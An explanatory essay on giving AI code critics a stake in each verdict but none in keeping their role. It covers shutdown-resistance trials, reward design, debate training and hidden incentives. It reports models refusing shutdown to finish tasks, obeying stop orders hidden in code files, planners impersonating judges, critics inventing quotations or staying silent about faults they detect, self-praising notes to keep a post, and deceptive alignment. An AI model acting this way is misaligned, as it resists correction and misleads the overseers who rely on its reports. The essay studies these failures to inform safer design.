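# Short-horizon and mildly optimizing objectives for AI critics: motive without a stake in staying on

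## Why a critic needs a motive, and why that motive is a risk

An AI critic examines another AI system's work and reports the faults in it. Whoever produces a piece of work is badly placed to judge it, so developers use a separate critic, much as companies hire auditors. The critic only helps if it looks for faults and reports what it finds, so its designers have to give it, through training or instructions, something that functions as a motive. But a critic disposed to make sure work is reviewed well may also come to protect its own position as reviewer, and so resist being replaced. Developers therefore have to work out how far they can shorten the motive's time horizon, or limit how hard the critic pursues it, before the critic stops catching faults.

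Saying that an AI critic has an interest means only that it tends to act to secure some outcome, and implies nothing about whether it has experiences. The evidence for this tendency is the critic's behaviour, or what its training reinforces.

### Work divided among roles

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described a general version of this division of labour, which he calls the open agency model. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce competing proposals. Critics help to compare the proposals, other systems carry out the selected plan in small steps, and monitoring of the results informs the next revision. Drexler argues for this model over a unitary agent, a single system that holds a goal, plans in private and then acts. His follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, lists the roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting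 and updating. Humans choose among the plans, supported by AI evaluation. Other designs borrow directly from constitutions. *AgentCity* (2026), for example, has legislative, executive and adjudicating branches for AI agents.

Drexler describes roles, and one system can fill several of them. The critic may be the same large model as the planner with a different prompt, so dividing the labour does not by itself make the critic weaker or give it different blind spots.

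Open-ended goals can give a system reason to gather power in secret, so Drexler also limits every task with a deadline and a budget, which give it much less reason to do so. *Role Architectures* goes further and recommends episodic work, in which each task is an independent trial that starts from the same fixed model with no memory of the last one. Even drafting a ten-year plan can be a short task of this kind. Drexler acknowledges that some jobs need storage that persists between episodes. He suggests keeping the stored material readable so that people can audit it, but grants that this may reduce capability somewhat.

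At a software company, for example, the planner is an AI coding system that writes a change to the program that issues refunds. The critic reads the change, runs tests and files a report. An engineer uses the report to decide whether to accept the change, and another system puts accepted changes into service. Each review is one episode. Suppose the change passes every existing test but removes a check that prevented duplicate refunds. The company wants to know how likely the critic is to catch that.

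*Checking power* is the probability that the critic finds and reports a serious fault when one is present, at a stated rate of false alarms. The definition includes the rate because a critic that objects to everything catches every fault but is useless. Suppose the planner submits 1,000 changes, 40 of them with a serious fault. The critic reports 30 of the 40 and raises a false alarm on 48 of the 960 sound changes, so its checking power is 75% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Another critic catches 36 of the 40 but objects to 288 sound changes, so it has a checking power of 90% at a rate of 30%. The two critics' checking power can be compared only when both run at the same false-alarm rate.

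The ten misses can also have different causes. Perhaps the critic never noticed six of the faults, and noticed the other four but left them out of its report. It then found 34 of 40 and reported 30 of those 34, which gives the same 75% overall. More skill at spotting faults would help with the six, but the four depend on motive, as do any of the six the critic missed because it stopped reading early.

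### Ambition against ambition

The American founders did not trust instructions to make officials check one another, and the same doubt applies to telling a critic to look for faults. James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it), starts from the premise that written rules fail to keep the branches of government apart. Madison's remedy is to arrange the offices so that each keeps the others in their places. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. For the software company, this would mean that the team running the planner should not pick the critic.

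Madison did not think independence was enough. He wanted the people in each branch to have both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist encroachment. The critic's means are access to the code, a machine to run tests on and a way to reach the engineer. Without the right motive, though, it could use these badly. Madison saw this risk in an absolute executive veto, which the holder might use too timidly on ordinary occasions and abuse on extraordinary ones. A code reviewer can also fail in both directions, by letting faults through or by blocking sound work.

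Madison relies on a motive officials already have. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he writes, and the interest of the man must attach to the rights of the place. A senator guards the Senate's powers because they are his while he sits there. This is clever because it does not require virtue. It is also risky, because an official who defends his office against rivals has much the same reason to defend his hold on it against the people entitled to remove him. Madison counts it as a gain that permanent tenure soon frees judges from any sense of owing something to whoever appointed them.

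That independence would be a defect in an AI reviewer. Its developers may discover a flaw that the reviewer cannot detect itself, and they need to be able to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. Under their conditions, as restated in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the system shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent its shutdown, and has no incentive to cause it. The last condition matters because a reviewer that gets itself switched off whenever a hard case comes along is no use.

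An AI system can develop an aversion to correction without anyone building it in. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals already give a system a reason to avoid further updates to its goals. Some of the aversion may also be a useful trait carried too far. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) observes that an agent which gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but that an agent is mistaken if it treats a human order to stop as just another setback. A good critic needs persistence because it has to keep looking for problems after the first few tests pass.

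### A stake in the verdict and a stake in the post

Madison's official cares about the outcome of a dispute largely because he cares about his position. For an AI role, it helps to separate these two concerns. A *stake in the verdict* is a disposition to get the current review right, while a *stake in the post* is a disposition to keep the role of critic afterward. The size of the stake in the post depends on *continuation value*, which is how much the critic would gain, by its own objective, from keeping its role in later episodes.

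A little algebra shows how the two interact. Suppose the critic has found the refund fault. Let g be the extra reward it gets in this episode for reporting the fault rather than keeping quiet, let d be the amount by which reporting lowers its chance of keeping the role, and let V be its continuation value. A critic that maximizes its total expected reward will report the fault when

g > d × V.

If V is zero, only the verdict affects the reviewer's choice. If V is large and the engineers tend to drop reviewers that hold up releases, d is positive and the reviewer can do better by staying silent. If they drop reviewers that miss faults, d is negative and the reviewer's stake in keeping its post strengthens its stake in the verdict, which is the case Madison was counting on.

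The same quantity, V, also determines whether the critic has reason to resist replacement. Suppose the critic can praise its own record in a notes file that later reviewers and engineers consult. If doing so raises its chance of staying on by e but loses it c elsewhere, it gains whenever e × V exceeds c. If V is zero, even a small loss makes such a move not worthwhile, however capable the critic is. It therefore seems best to build a critic that has a stake in the verdict but no stake in keeping its post.

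Drexler thinks this is realistic. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his views, he argues that evolution made self-preservation the precondition for everything else in animals, whereas developers optimize models for task performance. On this view, whether a model has a drive to survive depends on its design and the structure of its task. He expects critics and monitors to work against the planner because that is their role, with no "self" whose survival they serve. This is close to the reverse of Madison's approach, which took ambition as given and tried to put it to use.

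However, Drexler's earlier essay *Role Architectures* notes that people keep and spread the kinds of system whose results appeal to them, which creates a selection pressure even if the systems do no planning. If engineers renew the critics whose reports they enjoy reading, the surviving critics will tend to be agreeable, even if none of them is disposed to stay.

Zero continuation value also doesn't remove a critic's motive to avoid being stopped during an episode. Until the review ends, an order to stop threatens a reward that the critic is disposed to secure. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by inserting shutdown requests into recorded software sessions and giving seven models a way to verify that the request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a coding benchmark, 3.6% on a command-line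 benchmark, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Unfinished work was a common explanation. Depending on the setting, 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses put the task first, and another 5% to 14% cited work that was nearly done. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine, then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Stated reasons do not establish motives, as Biyani and colleagues caution, and many responses gave no reason or called the request suspicious. The models were also working as planners, not critics. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models had a stake in the task at hand, even without a stake in staying on.

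The significance of such results is open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the existing evidence can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown where doing so would be catastrophic. It suggests that most of the results from twelve of the models in earlier experiments by Schlatter and colleagues might well count against widespread resistance. Rates of one or two per cent are consistent with that caution, but they are not zero, and a critic's developers would want to know how they change when the stakes of the review go up.

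Simply making critics easier to stop creates another risk. In a separate test without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid stop orders in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 18 of the 20 orders hidden in code files. Because a critic has to read the planner's code, a planner could switch off the review by writing a stop order into its own submission if the critic obeys every such order it finds. A corrigible critic therefore has to accept correction only from people authorized to give it.

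### Whether motive is the bottleneck

The legal scholar Noam Kolt would object to the premise of much of this. The law governs human agents partly through their self-interest, using tools such as profit shares and penalties. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents have no such self-interest by default, and that building some in would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve and might make the agents harder to shut down. He also thinks incentives address the wrong problem, because the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than disloyalty. A customer-service system that misstates company policy when it meets an unfamiliar question is not disloyal in the way that a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense is.

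If Kolt is right about critics, the critic in the software example missed all ten faults because it could not see them, and the company should spend its money on better training and tools, or on a reviewer with different blind spots. Designers could also bound the critic's motive with little loss of checking power, because the motive would add little to begin with. Kolt's objection would therefore support the case for a critic with no stake in its future.

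Kolt's point probably holds only in part. He is discussing incentives offered to an agent that already exists, whereas the reward in training helps to make the critic what it is. Trainers who reward a critic for agreeing with the engineer will get a critic that agrees, however well it reads code. Kolt was also writing in early 2025, when agents that could order groceries through a web browser were new. As systems get better at finding faults, a larger share of the remaining misses should come from critics not looking hard enough or not reporting what they find. His point is best taken as a warning about measurement, because a drop in checking power after a change of motive means little unless one knows how many faults the critic was able to find in the first place.

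Designers who want a critic to have a stake in its verdict but not in keeping its role can choose from four methods. The first two shorten the period over which the critic has a motive, and the last two limit how strongly it optimizes. Under *episodic rewards*, the critic receives its full reward at the end of each review and gets no credit for anything that happens afterwards. A *time-limited role* ends after a fixed term, when another system takes over the reviewing. In *satisficing*, the critic accepts any critique whose value reaches a set threshold and doesn't search for a better one. In *quantilization*, it samples at random from the best fraction q of possible critiques, weighted by how likely a trusted source, such as a careful human reviewer, would be to write them.

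## How a reward can make a critic look for faults within a single episode

If a critic's reward ends with the review, its only motive to look for faults must come from that review. A human inspector may also work carefully to keep the employer's future business, but a critic with zero continuation value gains nothing from future dealings. The obvious design is to reward the critic for each fault it catches and penalize it for each false alarm. This works while faults are common, but it can fail once the planner gets good, because most plans then have no faults to catch.

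### The solver-auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a game between a solver and an auditor, which correspond to the planner and the critic. The paper borrows from the economics of law enforcement, where an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

The critic can either audit the planner's work, which means sending it for a fuller and more expensive check, or let it through. Every audit costs the critic r_audit. If the work is faulty, the critic earns r_catch. If the work is sound, the audit was a false alarm and the critic pays r_fp. Letting the work through pays nothing either way. With p as the chance that the work is sound, the critic's expected gain from an audit is

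(1 − p) × r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit = r_catch − r_audit − p(r_catch + r_fp).

Agarwal and colleagues call this the audit margin. A reward-maximizing critic audits when the margin is positive and stops when it is negative.

Suppose the software company sets r_catch at 1, r_fp at 0.5 and r_audit at 0.1. The margin is then 0.9 − 1.5p, which reaches zero at p = 0.6. Once more than 60% of the planner's changes are sound, the critic does best by letting everything through. At p = 0.95, each audit lowers its reward by 0.525 on average. For auditing to break even, the company would have to raise the catch reward to 11.5, because a 5% chance of earning 11.5 equals the expected false-alarm penalty of 0.475 plus the 0.1 deducted for the audit.

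The planner adapts too. Agarwal and colleagues assume that it gets some benefit, Ω, from submitting faulty work, perhaps because earlier training rewarded answers that were persuasive but wrong. If an audit exposes the fault, the planner's reward drops from r_A to r_M. Sound work therefore pays better only if the critic audits often enough. But when the work improves, the critic has less reason to audit, and when audits become rare, the planner has less reason to do sound work. The two incentives balance at a *mixed equilibrium*, where each side randomizes and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone:

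- The planner's work is sound with probability (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).
- The critic audits with probability Ω / (r_A − r_M).

In the example, the planner's work is sound 60% of the time. If Ω is 0.5 and the planner's penalty for exposure is 2, the critic audits a quarter of the changes. If the company doubles that penalty, the critic audits only an eighth of the changes in equilibrium, and the work is still sound 60% of the time. Raising the critic's catch reward to 11.5 instead brings the share of sound work up to 95%, because the quality of the planner's work depends on the critic's rewards. The planner's own rewards affect only how often the critic audits.

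Human inspectors show part of this pattern. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishments led people to inspect less, although potential offenders responded to the punishments more strongly than the equilibrium predicts. The experiments tested whether people choose to inspect, but did not test whether inspectors who see almost only sound items also get worse at recognizing the rare bad one, which would lower checking power further.

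The critic's motive to look for faults in this game fails within the episode. Either a longer future or larger stakes in the current review would repair it. With larger stakes, the critic still gains nothing from keeping its role, but it has more reason to avoid interruption before the review ends.

Larger stakes also change how much evidence the critic needs. The basic game has the critic decide without reading the work. If it reads first, p becomes its estimate for that particular change, and it does best to raise an alarm whenever the chance of a fault exceeds

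(r_fp + r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

That is 40% with the original rewards and 5% with a catch reward of 11.5. Some of the extra catches therefore happen because the critic is more willing to object, which also adds false alarms. The company can't count those catches as an improvement in the critic's ability to find faults.

A skilled critic needs a smaller increase in the catch reward. Suppose the critic from the earlier example, which catches 75% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of sound changes, loses 0.1 for every change it reads. Reading is then worthwhile until about 84% of changes are sound, and at 95% a catch reward of 3.3 is enough to keep it worthwhile. Skill delays the point at which the critic has no reason to read, but a good enough planner will still reach it.

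### Rewards that change during training

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixed equilibrium is generally not stable, so two models that learn step by step may never settle there. They propose changing the rewards as the models learn.

The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the planner and critic train under one fixed table of rewards. In the outer loop, a controller tests the pair on fresh tasks and scores the results on a scale the developers chose. A correct answer that the critic lets through scores 1, a caught fault 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed fault −1. The controller then picks one of eight reward tables for the next round. One of them raises the reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and lowers a false-alarm penalty from 1 to 0.55. The controller is more likely to pick tables that have scored well recently, but its choice is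 partly random so that it continues to try the others.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weights model, in both roles. The planner either wrote a Python solution or declined. The critic then either declined or wrote a single test that a correct program should pass and the planner's program should fail. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the planner and 75 for the critic. For comparison, they trained one pair with rewards of 0 and 1, another pair with the default reward table throughout, and a planner alone for the same total number of steps.

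Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the planner's hallucination rate, which they define as the share of all samples in which it submitted a wrong solution. Under changing rewards, the rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The three comparison runs ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the final rate was 52% lower than the best of them. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest questions, the rate was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for the pair with simple rewards.

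These figures are a poor measure of how good the critic became. Much of the improvement came from the planner declining problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the validation problems it had declined, 86% of its answers failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem. The critic's raw number of catches fell. When the researchers mixed planners and critics from different stages of training, critics from round 22 did better on average than those from the final round. On LiveCodeBench, the planner declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the planner trained with simple rewards, and the pair scored worse on the developers' own scale than the model did before training. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

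In the run with the default table, the critic declined to write a test 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the audit margin: as the planner improved, the critic no longer had enough reason to inspect. But that may be only part of the explanation, since 59.8% of the samples on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of the run. The default table deducted 2 points for an invalid test and 0.15 for a test that missed a bug, but nothing for staying silent about faulty code, so a critic that often wrote bad tests would score best by staying silent, even with many faults to find.

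### When staying silent pays better than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this choice in a coding task. A model reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which the function should fail. Nobody checks the verdict "correct", which always earns a reward of b. A program checks the input, and the model earns r only if that input exposes a real bug.

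Let s be the share of the critic's attempted counterexamples that work. On a buggy function, an attempt earns s × r on average, while calling the function correct earns b for certain. Reporting the bug is therefore the better choice when

s × r / b > 1.

If a critic's counterexamples work 73.5% of the time, r must be at least 1.36 times b. Training uses GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the choice that gets more reward tends to become more common.

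Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven settings, including two small code models, logic problems and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed into almost always giving the easy, unchecked answer. At the lower ratios where runs did collapse, at most 3% of the final verdicts were honest. Most of the evidence comes from small models, but they got this result without fitting any constants to the data.

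The collapsed models could still tell right from wrong. In ten of them, trained on logic problems, a simple classifier fitted before this training to the model's activations could still separate the two kinds of problem afterward. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This matches cases where a critic notices a fault but leaves it out of its report.

Too large a reward for catching bugs causes the opposite failure, in which the critic objects to correct programs. Half of the programs in the coding task were correct. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of the correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, this fell to 45% and 52%, while the models called 93% and 87% of the buggy programs buggy. These are single runs, but a critic that objects to about half of all sound work would be very expensive to use. The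 company therefore can't assume that raising the reward for catches will keep improving the critic's checking power.

Rewarding only catches that work also helps. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic problems, all four runs with the real checker recovered from an early decline, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the models got better at making them, and s rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. This suggests giving a large reward early in training and cutting it once the critic has improved. On harder logic problems, three runs on that schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where models trained at that ratio from the start fell as low as 4% to 15%.

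### Planted faults and surprise reviews

Developers can also make faults more common by planting them, without changing the rewards. Suppose a fraction x of the changes the critic reviews contain planted faults, and 95% of the rest are sound. The share of sound changes is then 0.95 × (1 − x). It falls to 60%, the point where auditing breaks even under the original rewards, when x is about 37%.

| Share of the planner's work that is sound | Catch reward needed without planted faults | Planted share needed with a catch reward of 1 |
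|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 95% | 11.5 | 37% |
| 99% | 59.5 | 39% |

As the planner improves, the catch reward has to grow without limit, but the planted share never has to exceed 40%. Planting is still expensive at that level, because for every 100 real changes the company has to create about 58 faulty ones, pay for their review, and make sure none of them goes into service.

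If the critic loses 10 points each time it misses a planted fault, the share of planted faults needed at p = 0.95 falls from 37% to about 4.6%. The economist David Rahman, whose work Agarwal and colleagues cite, similarly concluded that an employer can keep a human monitor honest by arranging occasional violations and checking whether the monitor reports them.

Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a related scheme that needs no fake faults, so every miss it exposes is real. A judge reviews every change the critic flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is drawn after the critic gives its verdict, so the critic can't predict which passes will be checked, and it can be penalized for faults the judge finds in them. If faults are rare, the penalty would have to be severe. If 5% of changes are faulty and the judge reviews 10% of passed changes, a critic that passes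 everything would have a miss exposed in only one of 200 changes on average. The penalty for a miss would then have to be 105 to keep the critic in the example auditing.

Planted faults work only if the critic can't tell them from real ones, because otherwise it has a reason to catch the planted faults and ignore the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov made their buggy programs by changing a correct program in one place, which is easy to do at scale. The missing duplicate-refund check in the software example might be harder to imitate, because the surrounding code still looks reasonable and passes every existing test.

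The mix of sound and faulty work in training also matters. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model on buggy programs alone, it quickly learned to report bugs, but after 30 steps it judged none of the correct programs to be correct, down from 80% before training. A company that plants many faults therefore has to keep enough sound work in the critic's training and measure false alarms on real submissions.

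Because the company knows where it planted the faults, it can measure directly how well the critic finds them. It can also decide the reward as soon as the review ends, without waiting months for customers to find a bug.

### Critics whose claims a program can check

Critics are convenient to train on software because a program can often check their verdicts by running the code. The simplest reward is symmetric. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model trained to judge whether a coding agent's work passes its tests, with +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Under that reward, the critic should report a fault only if it thinks a fault is more likely than not. If 95% of the work is sound, a critic that approves everything is right 95% of the time, so the audit-margin problem returns unless the training set contains enough failures.

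Training a critic alongside the planner can keep the critic from becoming predictable. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic picks out a likely failure, an external program checks it, and both models learn from the result. The planner's programs passed 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.1% when the critic stayed fixed. The fixed critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the planner could avoid detection by simplifying or shortening its output without fixing the bugs. The difference is only 1.2 percentage points, but it shows why a critic may need to keep learning even if it gets no reward for future outcomes.

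*ExecuCritic* (2026) also ties the critic's reward to the results of running code. Compared with training a coder alone, it reduced the remaining errors in all seven categories of bug, with the largest fall, 34%, in mistakes with imports and programming interfaces. The paper reports no attempts to exploit the reward and suggests that the link to actual execution may be the reason. The method requires a test for every training problem, and developers lack such tests for many kinds of work. Its error figures and the pass rates from *RLAC* describe the planner's finished programs, so they show that critics can help but don't measure checking power.

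### Debate as a contest settled in one exchange

When no program can check a planner's answer, developers can train the planner and critic through *debate*, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. The planner gives an answer, the critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. The contest is zero-sum and ends with the verdict, so the critic needs no stake in later debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave some early evidence that this training could help the judge decide correctly.

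In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both planner and critic on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes accepted it, the planner received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

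When trained with a judge but no critic, the planner learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak as training continued. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

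Debate also avoids the problem in the solver-auditor game, because the critic isn't penalized for attacking. In that game's terms, r_fp and r_audit are both zero, so the critic always has something to gain from an attack, however rarely the planner is wrong. For the same reason, it has no incentive to hold back when the work is sound. The critic often admitted that an answer was right early in training, but by late training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it raised pedantic objections to the wording of the problems.

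The consequences were worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. The critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the planner had misread the question. Letting the planner reply helped the judge, but the planner's replies also became more aggressive. Even with the standard judge, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length in early experiments that had no word limit. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. An invented bug may take the engineer at the software company hours to rule out.

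In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the planner and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, as checked against known answers. The critic learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. A critic may therefore find a fault and still fail to convince the judge, and rewarding it for looking harder won't fix that.

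Other work suggests that the judge limits what debate can do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points to a difference between human and AI judges. This is encouraging for a company whose engineers read the critic's reports themselves, but less so for training, which needs far more verdicts than people could give.

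A better-designed contest may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a form of debate that theorists designed to stop a planner from hiding a flaw inside a complicated argument. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first then chooses which one to examine further. Honest play should win in theory, but the models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through gradient-based training. They reject the explanation that the models were merely too small, but their evidence is limited because both roles started from a one-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the one Kenton and colleagues trained.

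## Ending reward at the episode boundary, and whether the motive ends there too

The critics described so far receive all their reward by the end of one review or debate, which is meant to set continuation value to zero. This can fail if the training set-up carries credit across the episode boundary. It can also fail when training works as planned, because a model's aims may not match the reward function that shaped them.

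### What the training update credits

Suppose episode k has T steps, such as opening a file, running a test or writing a line of the report. The *episodic return* adds up the rewards from that episode alone:

R_k = r_k(1) + r_k(2) + … + r_k(T).

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, then changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = α × (R_k − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

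Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the critic takes action a_t in situation s_t, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The baseline b is the average return for similar episodes, and α sets the step size. The update makes the actions in a review a little more likely if the review went better than average, and less likely if it went worse. The next review's return, R_(k+1), does not appear in this update and affects only the actions of the next review.

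Suppose that when the critic praises its own record in a notes file, its reward falls by 0.05 in the current review, because writing the note takes time, and rises by 0.5 in the next review, because the engineers then trust its reports more. Under the episodic return, the note receives a credit of −0.05 on average, so training makes such notes rarer. If the company instead trained on R_k + γR_(k+1) + γ²R_(k+2) + …, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the note would receive −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.40, and training would reinforce it.

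### A record without a future

The best argument for this design is that a critic can learn from its mistakes without caring about its future. A human reviewer who missed the refund fault takes more care next time partly because she worries that she could lose her job over another miss. A critic doesn't need that worry, because training makes the actions that led to a bad review less likely, and the next review starts from the changed weights. After 10,000 reviews, the critic may have learned to distrust passing tests and to check every payment path for duplicates, without ever having had a reason to want another review.

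Episodic training can also use information that takes months to arrive. Suppose the critic passes a change in January and customers find a bug in it in June. The company can add the change to its training archive, and a critic that reviews it in July can receive its reward immediately because the company already knows about the bug. Delaying the January reward until June would be riskier, because the critic would then have a reason to influence what customers found in the meantime.

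In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. They call it *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Flattering notes would still make later reviews go better, so the incentive to write them is present, but ending credit at the episode boundary hides it. Unlike a list of forbidden acts, hiding the incentive covers every way of investing in later episodes, including ways the designers haven't thought of. But it doesn't forbid any behaviour, so the critic may still write flattering notes by chance or for some other reason.

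### Effects that carry over to later episodes

Krueger and colleagues also tested whether learning algorithms keep such incentives hidden, using two very small tests in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable from the next step on, which makes later predictions easier. In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns more reward now, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step. They set the discount factor to zero, so a learner with the intended short horizon should always defect.

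Standard methods such as stochastic gradient descent passed. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes failed by cooperating with its future self as if it looked ahead, which it never does. This is probably because its estimates mix up an action's effects with the circumstances in which it usually takes that action. A learner that has been cooperating for a while mostly experiences cooperation just after its earlier self cooperated, so cooperation looks profitable. When it defects for a few rounds, it soon faces the results of its own earlier defections, so defection looks unprofitable.

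Even without a notes file, a code reviewer can affect its own later work, because its reports change the code it will review next. It might keep asking for a programming style that it finds easy to judge. Krueger and colleagues simulated a similar problem in news recommendation, where a system can improve its predictions either by learning what readers like or by making them more predictable.

Policy gradients with a suitable baseline should be less prone to the error in Q-learning, because they compare actions taken from the same starting point. GRPO does this directly when it samples several reviews of one change. The company can make the comparison cleaner by starting every training review from a stored copy of the code and notes, so that no review can affect another. It can't do this in live use, but live reviews don't train the critic if the company no longer updates the weights there.

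### Selection among whole models

Krueger and colleagues saw the most striking failures when they added a second layer of learning, *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals it scores them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This often led to high failure rates on the two tests, although the rewards had not changed. In the simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed readers' interests earlier, faster and by more.

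Suppose the company runs several critics for 100 reviews each, every critic on its own project. One of them leaves notes that lower its reward by 0.02 on each review and raise it by 0.05 on the next. Each policy-gradient update gives the notes a credit of −0.02. But over the whole run the notes take away 2 points and add 4.95, because 99 of them have a later review to help. If the company then keeps the critic with the highest total, the notes improve its chances, so selection rewards the investment that the episodic return was meant to hide.

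Almost every developer selects models, if only by choosing which version to release, but a single choice is weak pressure. Picking the best of 16 candidates supplies at most four bits of information about what the developer wants, and most of that will reflect differences in skill. Population-based training selects many times and directly copies the weights of successful models. The controller that Agarwal and colleagues used to adjust the critic's rewards lies in between, because it learned from results over many episodes but didn't copy successful models.

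Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own investments. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next selection. This worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation, so a company shouldn't rely on moving critics between projects. Scoring all the candidates on the same archived changes, each from a clean start, seems safer. Because no candidate inherits its own earlier work, flattering notes and convenient coding styles can't raise a candidate's score.

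These 2020 experiments used simple learners that had no understanding of how they were being trained. They show that changing the training method alone can bring out a long-horizon incentive, but not how often this happens with large language models.

### Memory that outlasts the review

A critic can do better work with a memory file, where it can record that a module has produced duplicate refunds before or that a test suite is unreliable. But a file that helps the critic's successors find faults can also help the critic keep its role. For example, the note "This reviewer caught the last two payment bugs" gives an engineer useful context, but it is also a reason to keep the reviewer.

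A memory file alone doesn't change the training update. The difficulty starts when the developers train the critic to use it well. If the return stops at the end of each review, taking notes uses time without raising it, so training will discourage note-taking. To teach good note-taking, the developers would have to sum the rewards over a stretch of, say, 50 reviews. Those reviews then form a single episode, and a note in the third review gets credit for rewards in the fortieth, whether the note is a useful warning or self-praise.

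The company could avoid this by rewarding a note within the review in which the critic writes it, for instance by having someone judge whether the note is accurate and relevant to the code. It could also have another system write the notes. Wiping the memory closes the channel altogether, but the critic loses whatever it had learned about the project. In any case, calling one review an episode doesn't limit the critic's reward to that review if the training software adds up rewards over a longer period.

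### Aims that training can't see

Even if no credit crosses the episode boundary, a critic may start training with an aim that extends beyond it. Language models learn from human writing before reinforcement learning, and that writing is full of people who plan years ahead and don't want to die or lose their jobs. If a critic cares about something in the long run and understands that its developers will retrain it for poor reviews, it has a reason to review well. Good reviews earn a high return, so the update reinforces what the critic is doing. Researchers call it *deceptive alignment* when a model behaves as its developers want during training in order to keep an aim they don't want.

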